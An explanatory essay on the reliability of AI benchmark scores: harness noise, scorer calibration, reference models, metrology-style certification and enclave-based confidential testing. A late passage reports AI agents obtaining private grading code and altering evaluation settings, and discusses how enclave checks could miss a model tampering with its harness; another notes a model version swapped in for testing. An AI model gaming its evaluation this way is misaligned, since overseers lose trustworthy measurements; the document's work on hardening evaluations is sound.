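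Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, published in February 2026, reports how computing resources affect a model's benchmark score. Researchers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 six times with the same model, harness and tasks but different resource limits. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Under the strictest setting, the system killed a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. That share fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended amount and to 0.5% with no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

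Fewer crashes explain only part of this rise. Between the strictest setting and three times the recommended amount, crashes fell sharply but the score barely moved, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then raised the score by almost 4 points, although infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. The rest of the gain must have come from solutions that the limit had ruled out. For example, one task requires fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models start by installing large data-science packages, which uses up the memory before they attempt a solution. Others could write the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit.

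Tight resource limits favour models that program economically, while generous ones favour models that use heavy tools. Either could be a reasonable test, but their scores are not comparable. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic ran these experiments only on its own models. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

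Time limits have a similar effect. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing both the memory and the time limits of Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that kept running out of time. The time limit also includes the time the agent spends waiting for the model to reply, so the same model can score lower on a slower server.

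*Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page of notes on the benchmark of that name, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% at the standard time limits. The model scored 92.1% when Anthropic extended the limits to four hours and used a corrected set of tasks. Anthropic made both changes together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had misleading instructions or faulty marking scripts, and others had stopped working properly because outside software had changed. The corrections raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order (rank correlation 0.958). As with the word pairs, the ranking was more reliable than the scores.

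The full version of this audit, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), excludes attempts that ended in an infrastructure failure, roughly 27% of the original data. How an evaluator treats such failures can matter more than any of the effects above. Suppose 270 of 1,000 attempts crash and the agent succeeds in 511 of the other 730. The agent scores 70% if the evaluator excludes the crashes and 51% if they count as failures.

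Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set new limits. Version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, which the leading models rarely exceed. Users can also now tell from the version number what to do with old scores. If the first number changes, they must run the test again. If only the second changes, they can re-mark the saved results, and if only the third changes, the old scores stand. Similarly, breaking the seal on a shop scale cancels its verification.

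Changing the scaffold seems to affect token use more than the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* describes a trial of two models in three scaffolds, on 50 tasks from a related benchmark. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But 8 points is only four of the 50 tasks, so the trial could easily have missed smaller effects. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight budget, a difference that large would probably affect the scores too.

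### These questions, or questions like them

Even with a perfect harness, a score from a small set of questions is uncertain. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, according to CodeSOTA. By the same calculation as for the 72% score earlier, a score of 70% on it has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points and a 95% range of about 6.4 points either way.

This figure combines two kinds of luck. A different set of questions might have suited the model better or worse, and the model might answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) treats them separately. Suppose each question has its own probability of a correct answer, and these probabilities have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If a benchmark has n questions and the model answers each one k times, the variance of the score is

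σ²/n + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²)/(n × k)

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the model's inconsistency. Repeating each question reduces only the second term.

For example, imagine a model that always gets 60% of the questions right, always gets 20% wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20%. Its expected score is 70%. Here σ² is 0.16 and the second part, μ(1 − μ) − σ², is 0.05. The 95% ranges are:

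| What the score is meant to estimate | 198 questions, one attempt each | 198 questions, ten attempts each | 792 questions, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these questions | ±3.1 points | ±1.0 | ±1.6 |
| Accuracy on questions like them | ±6.4 points | ±5.7 | ±3.2 |

In NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish between these two rows, calling the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". They tested 22 models on the benchmarks GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The simple formula that gives ±6.4 here is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy.

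NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully say that its model did better on GPQA Diamond without having enough evidence that it is better at questions of that kind. Estimates of generalized accuracy also need some caution, because nobody drew GPQA Diamond's 198 questions at random from a larger population.

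Keller and colleagues also use a more elaborate method, a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a method gives each AI model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the probability of a correct answer. If the ability is 1 unit above the difficulty, p is 73%, and if it is 1 unit below, p is 27%. Since all the models face the same questions, their results can be pooled to estimate how hard each question is. This usually gives a narrower range for generalized accuracy, provided that the formula fits the data.

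The difficulty estimates show that the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted how hard questions were for the models. The method can also separate variation in difficulty between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the penguin task, but the penguin questions varied more in difficulty.

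### When the same test gives a different score

Inconsistency is a practical problem for agents because a small difference early in a task can change every later step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems from three models in two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs was over 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

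If two agents are equally good and each one's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between their scores on a single run each has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 points. One agent would lead the other by more than 4 points about one time in twenty. An improvement of 2 or 3 points reported from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

Averaging several runs reduces this noise but hides whether an agent's failures are predictable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of two agents with the same accuracy, one that always fails on the same tasks and one that fails on different tasks each time. Only the first agent's owner can avoid the failures by not giving it those tasks. The comment therefore recommends that evaluators run every task several times and publish the variation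 for each task as well as the average.

### Why more questions do not remove bias

Collecting more data reduces sampling error and run-to-run noise, but not bias from the harness. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a score is less than half a point, yet changing the harness moved LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points. Published error bars normally leave out this bias because evaluators calculate them from results that all came from the same harness.

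*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise argues that adding tasks won't always fix an agent leaderboard. It uses four statistical methods to divide the variation in agents' results among tasks, models, interactions between tasks and models, and an unexplained remainder. If the methods identify different sources as the largest, it advises evaluators to conclude that the benchmark has not produced enough data to tell.

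Some evidence suggests that bias is now small on a simple, widely used test. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on leading models that eight developers released between 2023 and 2025, and compared its results with the published scores. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and no gap was statistically significant. This counts against the idea that developers routinely inflate their scores by a large amount, at least on this benchmark.

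But the comparison was not very sensitive. For DeepSeek R1, which scored 71.7% in Epoch AI's test, the standard error was 3.2 points, so only a gap of more than about 6 points would have been significant. Most of that error comes from the choice of questions, which was the same on both sides, so a comparison based only on the variation between runs could have detected a much smaller gap. Six of the seven developers that published their own figure reported a higher score than Epoch AI found. Across all seven, the developers' scores were an average of 1.1 points higher. If neither side had any bias, six or more of the seven would come out higher about 6% of the time. This evidence is too weak to show that the developers' scores were inflated, but a bias of a point or two is still possible and could reverse the order of two close competitors. To find a bias that small, evaluators would need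 to run one unchanging model on both harnesses, or give each harness answers whose correct marks they already knew.

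## Checking a test harness against known answers and reference models

Governments have certified software with known-answer tests since at least 1995. In these tests, a tester runs the software on an input whose correct output is already known and checks whether the software produces it. Two such schemes, one for measuring machines and one for encryption, show how an evaluation harness could be calibrated.

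### Forty-four sets of points

A coordinate measuring machine checks the shape of a manufactured part by recording the positions of points on its surface. Software then calculates, for example, the diameter of the cylinder that best fits the points. A software error can make the result wrong however accurate the machine is. Härtig, Müller and colleagues (2015), in *Online Validation of Metrological Software Using the TraCIM System*, warn that data processing now contributes significantly to measurement uncertainty, often because of seemingly trivial mistakes.

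Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), tests this software through an online service called TraCIM. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) coordinated the European project that built it. A customer pays for a test, and PTB's server sends sets of points. The test for least-squares software has 44 sets, each with 8 to 50 points, representing lines, planes, circles, cylinders, cones and spheres. The customer's software fits a shape to each set and returns the results, along with the software's name and version. The server compares these results with PTB's reference results.

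Testers can obtain a reference result by running trusted software on the points and cross-checking it with a second, independent program. They can also choose the answer first and construct points to fit it. For example, the deviations of the points (0, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (2, −0.1) and (3, 0.1) from the horizontal axis balance so that the axis is exactly the best-fitting line. Testers can therefore tell, without trusted software, that a program returning any other line has made an error.

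The customer states the largest error the software is allowed to make, and the software passes only if every result is within that limit. PTB does not accept limits below a certain size, because it might then fail software that works correctly.

Readers of a TraCIM report therefore need to look at the limit as well as the verdict. PTB's *Test Report* (2026) gives the program QUINDOS 2026 the verdict "passed", with deviations below 0.10 micrometres and 0.10 microradians. PTB's *Test Report* (2020) gives another program, Cyclone 3DR, the same verdict, but the limits are ten times looser for lengths (1.00 micrometre) and a thousand times looser for angles (100 microradians).

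Each report covers one named program on 44 simulated data sets. PTB does not run the software itself, so it relies on the customer to declare which program produced the results, and the report notes this. Because the 44 sets are fixed, a dishonest customer could in principle store the right answers. On the other hand, the institute that runs a TraCIM test is liable for the correctness of its reference results, and a customer can repeat the test after any update without sending the software anywhere.

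### Encryption, and what happens after a patch

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that a product uses to encrypt or sign data. US federal agencies that protect sensitive information with cryptography must use modules validated to the FIPS 140 standard. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the validation in two stages.

The first stage tests the algorithms. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, a NIST server receives a list of what the software supports, such as which message lengths, and generates inputs to match. The software returns its outputs, and the server checks them. A hash function has only one correct output for a given input, so this test needs no tolerance. NIST never receives the software. TraCIM deals directly with the customer, but only accredited laboratories can use the NIST server that leads to a certificate.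 Everybody else can practise on a free demonstration server.

Before a module that passes this stage can be validated, an accredited laboratory must also test the whole module against the standard. Two government reviewers then examine the laboratory's evidence and send back questions until they are satisfied, according to NIST's *Process from Vendor to Validation*.

The public entry for a validated module gives its version and the environment in which the laboratory tested it. NIST's *Validated Modules* says that the government has not checked the vendor's description of the module and that the standard has no requirements about suppliers. A product that contains a validated module is not itself validated, so buyers should ask for a signed letter confirming that the module does all of the product's cryptography. Many entries also have conditions. NIST's *Caveats* gives the example "When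 operated in approved mode", for a module that an owner can also run in ways the standard does not allow.

After five years, a certificate's entry normally moves to a historical list, and agencies should not put the module into new systems. If somebody finds a flaw, the authorities can revoke the validation, add a warning or leave it unchanged. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* lets outsiders challenge a validation, but the laboratory that did the original testing gives its opinion first, and the authorities then decide whether they agree.

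Software updates have caused the most trouble. Security advice is to install patches promptly, but a patch can invalidate the certificate by changing the module or its environment. The agency must then choose between a validated module with a known vulnerability and a repaired one without a valid certificate. NIST acknowledges that it has struggled to keep its reviews up to speed with faster software releases. In April 2026 it published a draft guide to automating the process (NIST, 2026).

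Both schemes suggest ways to test a harness. The scorer can have its own known-answer test, as cryptographic algorithms do, but the harness also needs to be tested as a whole because the prompt can be faulty even when the scorer works correctly. Harnesses change often, so most of the checking should be automatic.

### Five hundred stored answers

An evaluator calibrates a scorer by giving it stored answers whose correct marks are known and counting its mistakes. No new model takes part, so any error comes from the scorer.

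For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can work backwards, as with the four points above. If the right answer is C, the evaluator writes it as "C", "(C)", "The answer is C" and "C, not B", then does the same for the wrong letters. A scorer written in ordinary code gives the same verdict on the same answer every time, so if it rejects "(C)", somebody should fix the bug rather than estimate how often it occurs.

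Open-ended answers need human markers, and often an AI scorer, which will make some mistakes that nobody can simply fix. The certificate has to report wrong answers that the scorer passed separately from correct answers that it failed.

The certificate below is invented, but it follows the rules for calibration certificates in trade.

| Item | Entry on the invented certificate |
|---|---|
| Instrument | Scorer 2.3.1 in Harness 5.0, with a frozen judge model (checksum recorded) and marking guide 4 |
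| Reference standard | 500 stored answers to short science questions, written by three named models |
| How people set the correct marks | Two experts marked each answer separately, and a third settled disagreements |
| Correct answers wrongly failed | 14 of 300, or 4.7% (95% range 2.8% to 7.7%) |
| Wrong answers wrongly passed | 6 of 200, or 3.0% (95% range 1.4% to 6.4%) |
| Bias on these 500 answers | −1.6 percentage points |
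| Uncertainty of the bias for this mix of answers | ±1.7 points at 95% confidence |
| Settings | Temperature 0, one verdict per answer |
| Date of calibration | 1 December 2026 |
| Scope | These versions and settings, and answers like those tested |

The experts marked 300 of the answers correct, which is 60%. The scorer passed 286 of those and 6 of the others, for a total of 292, or 58.4%. Its bias is the difference, −1.6 points. The uncertainty is ±1.7 points, so the true bias for this mix of answers could just barely be zero, even though the scorer clearly fails some correct answers and passes some incorrect ones.

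The experts' marks are the reference standard here, and experts make mistakes too. Suppose they mismarked ten of the answers, or 2%. Wherever the scorer was right about one of those ten, the certificate would list the experts' mistake as the scorer's. In the worst case, half of the scorer's 20 recorded mistakes would actually be the experts'. This is far from meeting the inspectors' rule that a standard's error should be less than a third of the tolerance. A careful laboratory would therefore have several people recheck every answer on which the scorer and the experts disagree, plus a sample of those on which they agree.

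### Why a single correction will not do

Adding 1.6 points to every score from this scorer would be wrong for most models, because the scorer's error depends on how often the model succeeds. The scorer has more chances to fail correct answers by mistake when a model is strong, and more chances to pass wrong ones when it is weak.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic. Let t be the model's true success rate, a the share of correct answers that the scorer fails, and b the share of wrong answers that it passes. The average score will be

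t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

With the certificate's figures, this comes to 0.03 + 0.923t.

| True success rate | Average score from this scorer | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | +2.2 points |
| 39% | 39.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 58.4% | −1.6 points |
| 90% | 86.1% | −3.9 points |

The scorer flatters weak models and marks strong ones down. It also shrinks the gaps between models, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 9.2. An evaluator can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate from the score:

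t = (score − b) / (1 − a − b)

The correction changes a score of 72% to (0.72 − 0.03) / 0.923, or 74.7%. Because there are few stored answers, the correction is uncertain by about ±2.0 points.

The calibration uncertainty of ±2.0 points matters more on larger benchmarks. If the 72% came from 200 questions, the choice of questions would add ±6.7 points after correction. The combined uncertainty would be √(6.7² + 2.0²), or ±7.0 points, and a better calibration would hardly reduce it. With 14,000 questions, the choice of questions would add only ±0.8 points, and calibration would be the main source of uncertainty. To halve the calibration uncertainty, the laboratory would need about 2,000 stored answers instead of 500.

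The formula also shows why a certificate should give more than the scorer's overall rate of agreement with people. Another scorer could also agree with the experts on 480 of the 500 answers, but make all 20 of its mistakes by passing wrong answers. It would then pass 10% of wrong answers and fail no correct ones. It would give a model with a true success rate of 10% an average score of 19%, compared with 12.2% from the scorer on the certificate.

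### When the answers change

The correction works for models with different success rates, as long as a and b stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that their method remains unbiased when the calibration and test answers come from different distributions. However, the formula cannot account for a scorer that makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

An AI scorer's error rates can change when it grades a new model. Suppose the new model writes such fluent explanations that the scorer passes 10% of the model's wrong answers and fails none of its correct ones. If the model's true success rate is 75%, it will score 77.5%. Correcting that score with the error rates on the scorer's old certificate gives 80.7%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

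*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of using one calibration for several models. Calibrating the scorer separately for each model helps, but can also go wrong if the answers in the test differ from those in the calibration. The paper's proposed diagnostic checks would not detect this mismatch.

The scope line on the certificate therefore deserves as much attention as the error rates. A scorer calibrated on short science answers needs checking again before anyone uses it on legal advice, answers in Japanese, long AI agent records, or answers from a new model with an unfamiliar style.

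A small spot check is better than none, but it can easily miss a problem. Suppose experts pick out 50 wrong answers from the new model, and the scorer passes five or more of them. If the scorer still passed only 3% of wrong answers, this would happen about 2% of the time, so the evaluator should recalibrate. But if that rate had risen to 10%, the scorer would pass fewer than five about 43% of the time, so a clean result does not prove that the old certificate still applies.

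### One frozen model on two harnesses

Stored answers test only the scorer. They would not reveal that a harness left out a line of the prompt, cut long answers short or crashed a third of the tasks. The evaluator needs a reference model to detect those faults. This is an AI model with frozen weights and settings, which the evaluator runs on different harnesses to compare them.

The laboratory first runs the reference model on a harness it has examined closely and keeps the full record. It then runs the same model on the harness under test and compares the two records question by question. It compares the prompts first, since a program can find every difference between them in seconds, and then the answers and marks.

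Comparing individual questions reveals much more than comparing totals. Suppose the model gets 350 of 500 questions right on the reference harness (70%) and 330 of the same 500 right on the other (66%). If the totals came from two separate sets of questions, the 4-point gap would have an uncertainty of about ±5.8 points, and chance could easily explain it. Comparing the answers to each question might show that the model got 30 right only on the reference harness and 10 right only on the other. If the harnesses were equivalent, each of those 40 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about twice in a thousand comparisons. The evaluator can then read the 30 questions missed only on the other harness and look for a common cause, such as a limit on answer length.

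Equal totals are not enough either, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Some answers will change between runs on the same harness, so the laboratory should run its reference harness at least twice to learn how many changes are normal.

A check with only one reference model may fail to reveal a serious fault. MMLU scores from EleutherAI's harness and the original code differed by about 15 points for LLaMA-65B but only about one for LLaMA-7B. A laboratory with LLaMA-7B as its only reference would probably have approved the harness. It would be safer to use several models from different developers, including at least one that does well on the benchmark. A model that produces hardly any correct answers can't be used to test whether the harness marks correct answers wrong.

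To compare results question by question, both laboratories must record them in compatible formats. The Every Eval Ever project provides a format for this. Each record describes one run in four blocks: who produced the result, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores. An optional fifth block is a file of every prompt, answer and mark. Batzner and colleagues also record whether the model's developer or an outsider ran the test.

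Nobody can alter a record once the project has accepted it, so mistakes lead to a visible correction or retraction. If a setting is unknown, the record lists it as missing instead of giving a default value. Converters translate logs from the widely used harnesses HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect AI into the format. But the automatic check on new records mostly covers their form, such as whether required fields are present, so a false score in the correct format would pass. The question-by-question file is also optional, so many results can be stored but not compared in detail.

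### Repeating the check after every change

An evaluator should rescore the stored answers whenever the scorer, its marking guide or the judge model changes, and rerun the reference models whenever any other part of the harness changes. Rescoring takes little enough computation to run automatically each time a programmer edits the code. Running the reference models takes more, especially on long agent tasks, so the evaluator could use a small fixed set of questions for minor edits and do a full run before each release.

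The certificate would name the exact version of the code, and a new version would have no certificate until its tests had finished. Automatic tests might take hours instead of months, which would avoid the dilemma of the encrypted product with an urgent patch, as long as no official has to review each result by hand.

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes several parts of this procedure. It recommends recording the exact code, numbering each version of a test to show how large the change was, and keeping logs from both the AI judge and the model under test. It also includes a human check on AI judges, but does not give a sample size or a limit on the judge's errors.

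The Network also recommends something like a reference-model test, in which evaluators try a few questions before a full run and see whether the results are broadly consistent with published scores, including the developer's own. This can reveal that a hosting company is serving a damaged copy of the model. It is a weak check on a harness, though, because the developer's score may be the claim an outside evaluator wants to test, so a reference run has to come from someone with no stake in the result.

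The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST published it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The Network's July guidance still linked to that draft. Both documents are voluntary advice for evaluators, and neither sets up a service to test evaluators' software.

### Three joint tests

The Network's members have also tested models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) lists three exercises: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. It found no later exercises.

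The third exercise came closest to calibrating a scorer. Eight national institutes and the European Commission took part, but the United States did not. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore's strand tested both the agents and the models that judged their behaviour. It covered nine languages and measured how often the AI judges disagreed with human annotators.

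The participants focused mainly on problems of method and did not try to rank the models. That was sensible for a new kind of test, but it makes the exercise less useful as a comparison between laboratories. A single rate of disagreement does not separate wrong passes from wrong failures, so nobody could use it to correct a score. Differences between languages are also hard to separate from differences between laboratories if each institute works mainly in its own language.

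AI institutes could copy the stricter comparisons between national metrology institutes, using a reference model and a fixed set of questions in place of the object that those institutes pass around and measure. Suppose one institute reports 61.0% ± 1.0 and another 62.8% ± 1.2, with ranges that cover only variation between runs. The scores differ by 1.8 points, which is more than their combined uncertainty of √(1.0² + 1.2²), or about 1.6. At least one institute has a fault in its harness or has understated its uncertainty, and comparing their question-by-question records would help them find out which.

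### Who could keep the standards

Calibration is probably the control on trade instruments that transfers best to AI testing. It doesn't require agreement on what a benchmark ought to measure, because a scorer that rejects correct answers is faulty whether the questions are good or bad. The method already exists and works without access to the harness's source code. However, someone whom competing companies trust would still have to hold the stored answers and reference models.

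Metrology institutes are suited to this work because they have experience of publishing uncertainties, archiving tests and, under TraCIM, accepting liability for wrong reference results. Some are moving towards testing AI. PTB's *TraCIM Service* lists five tests, all for conventional calculations such as the shape of a gear or a screw thread, but PTB's *Digital validation services for metrological software and data* mentions tests in development for AI-based software in medicine and manufacturing.

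*Metrological AI Reliability Verification* (Zeuner and Couvreur, 2025) proposes checking AI used in measurement before it goes into service and periodically afterwards, because its behaviour can change in use. Zeuner and Couvreur, who work at METAS, the Swiss metrology institute, suggest that such a scheme could build on TraCIM. In 2025 they knew of no public scheme of this kind, and their own was still under development. These projects concern AI inside measuring instruments rather than software that measures AI, though an AI scorer arguably fits both descriptions.

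AI institutes know far more than metrology institutes about prompts, agents and how models fail. NIST has both kinds of expertise, since it already generates test inputs for cryptography and houses the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which drafted AI 800-2. Elsewhere, a metrology institute could run the test service while an AI institute supplied the known answers and chose the reference models.

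The stored answers would need to be replaced regularly, because a developer who knows all 500 can tune a scorer to them without making it better on others. NIST's cryptographic server avoids this by generating new inputs for each test. A harness service could easily do the same for multiple-choice questions, but new open-ended answers would need new human marks, and paying for the marking would probably be its largest running cost.

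A reference model is easier to preserve than a brass yard, since perfect copies of the model's weights cost almost nothing and a checksum can confirm that they haven't changed. The institute must be able to keep the weights itself, because a model available only through its developer's servers could change or disappear.

The institute would have to preserve the software and settings as well as the weights, because all three can change the answers, and keep the original outputs so that it could detect drift. It would also have to add stronger models every year or so as benchmarks become harder, and run the old and new models side by side before retiring any.

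## Keeping AI tests sealed

People who want AI tests "sealed" may want proof that nobody altered the test harness, much as the seal on a fuel pump reveals tampering. They may instead want questions that the model and its developer have never seen, much as a sealed envelope stops anyone from reading exam papers early.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret is separate from verifying the harness that runs them. The benchmark's owner can publish every question and still use checksums to show which version of the harness ran. An evaluator can also keep the questions secret but run them on a harness that somebody has altered.

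Trade measurement needs little secrecy. The volume of an inspector's prover can be public because knowing it doesn't affect the fuel. The fraudsters in California did, however, exploit public knowledge of the amounts inspectors routinely drew. AI tests need more secrecy because a model can learn from them, and a high score may then show only that it has memorized the answers.

### How a test gets used up

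Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of questions of a certain kind, but its training data included 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions, with their answers. If it remembers all 100 and gets 60% of the other 400 right, it scores 340 out of 500, or 68%, which is 8 points too high.

This kind of contamination is common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites work by Xu and others, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly supplied masked MMLU answers 57% of the time, well above chance. Contamination can happen by accident, because public questions spread to websites that developers later collect as training data.

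Keeping the questions off the web is not enough to keep them secret. An evaluator who tests a closed model through its developer's servers sends the questions there in plain text. The developer can promise, even by contract, not to store them, but the evaluator has no way to check.

Repeated use also makes a test's scores less reliable, even if the questions stay secret. Trask and colleagues mention a leading lab that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and then published the best scorer. If 27 equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score will be about 3 points above that version's true level on average. The developer can get this inflated score by picking the luckiest version, without seeing any of the questions.

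Testing the chosen version again on fresh questions would remove the 3 points. An evaluator could also limit the number of runs or publish a running count, like a fuel pump's totaliser.

### Gemini in a locked machine

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to test a closed model without either side revealing its secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that until then, either the evaluator gave the developer the questions or the developer gave the evaluator the model's weights. The pilot put the questions and the weights inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents private and can prove which code it ran.

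The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit evaluator, first tested it with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). The questions were requests for harmful help on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, had kept them in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the non-profit behind PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides.

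Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. For the AILuminate test this was a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. Whoever starts the machine can switch it off, but has no other special powers.
2. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation, a signed list of checksums for the software it has loaded. The request includes a fresh random number, so nobody can reply with an old list.
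3. Each party compares the checksums with the ones it expects, and sends nothing confidential if any of them differ.
4. The developer uploads the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the test code. Everything travels encrypted. The parties can exchange dummy versions beforehand to make sure that their programs work together.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out confidential parts, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
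6. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on. The enclave's encryption keys disappear when it shuts down.

The signature in step 2 depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm a signature came from a genuine chip. As with the signed readings from fuel pumps, the signatures can be trusted only if the numbers stay secret.

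Trask and colleagues did not publish the scores, the number of questions, the running time or the cost. The pilot is therefore evidence that parties with competing interests can share one machine, but it does not show how safe Gemini is. They put the computing overhead of an enclave at under 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measuring it. In their experience, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing.

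The pilot was a large advance on OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, which ran the old model GPT-2 on five rows of a public dataset. But Flash-Lite is a small model that fitted on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips, and the links between them would need encryption too. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) had said that such methods needed significant efficiency improvements before anyone could use them on frontier models. The pilot does not show whether those improvements have been made.

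### Whom the evaluator still has to trust

An attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software. In the general design, spying on a test would require the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer to collude. That is less reassuring when the cloud company also supplies the model, as Google did in the pilot.

Trask and colleagues, half of whom work for Google, acknowledge three weaknesses. The most serious is that AVERI could not inspect all of Gemini's own software, and the approved list could not cover it, because rewriting it with only open components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Code that runs a model has to handle the questions after the enclave decrypts them, so AVERI had to trust Google that none of that code copied them out.

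The operating system was another weak point. Its source code is public, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy to verify the checksum, because the build uses private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google probably couldn't have seen the evaluator's test prompts by accident, but Isaac and colleagues overstated the protection when they wrote that Google "cannot see" them. Preventing accidental access still matters, because accidental copying into training data is a large part of the contamination problem. A government that suspected a developer of deliberate cheating would want to run the test on a different company's cloud, using code that it could inspect in full.

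The attestation also does not show that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. A developer could upload a more cautious version for the test, much as Volkswagen's cars switched to cleaner settings when tested. To check for this, the evaluator could send some ordinary, non-secret questions to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. Researchers are developing more systematic ways to detect a change of weights from outside, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that they need to better understand the limits of these methods.

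The enclave also did not cover the whole test. AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff marked them, so the scorer was outside the seal, in calibration terms, and the attestation gives no assurance about the marking.

The name "double-blind" is also open to dispute. Isaac and colleagues use it to mean that neither side could see the other's secrets. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who received the drug, which stops their expectations from affecting the result. Google and AVERI both knew which model they were testing, and the staff who marked the answers presumably did too. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls an earlier use of the same tools "mutually confidential", which is clearer. A test could also be blind in the medical sense if the evaluator mixed in answers from other models and hid the models' names from the markers.

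All these precautions are aimed at people, but evaluators may have to seal out the model under test. In July 2026, according to OpenAI and the evaluation group METR, AI agents obtained private grading code and changed evaluation settings. Trask and colleagues seem too optimistic when they speculate that a model altering its harness would cause a checksum mismatch and halt the enclave at once. The enclave they describe takes its checksums as the software loads, and they warn that someone who could log in might change the code afterwards. Detecting such a change would require continuing to measure the software during the run. Marking the answers on a separate machine that the model cannot reach would be a simpler way to protect the scorer.

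### Questions that NIST keeps, and questions that retire

NIST uses a simpler arrangement and holds the questions itself. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) set out in a road map dated 24 July, tests models on data that developers have never seen. Taking part is voluntary. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the first tasks are for models that interpret both images and text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST tells them how leading models perform on the data.

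AITE is closer to calibration than to verification. NIST says that publishing a result does not mean the government endorses the product, and it warns that results from the few early datasets may not predict how a model will perform elsewhere.

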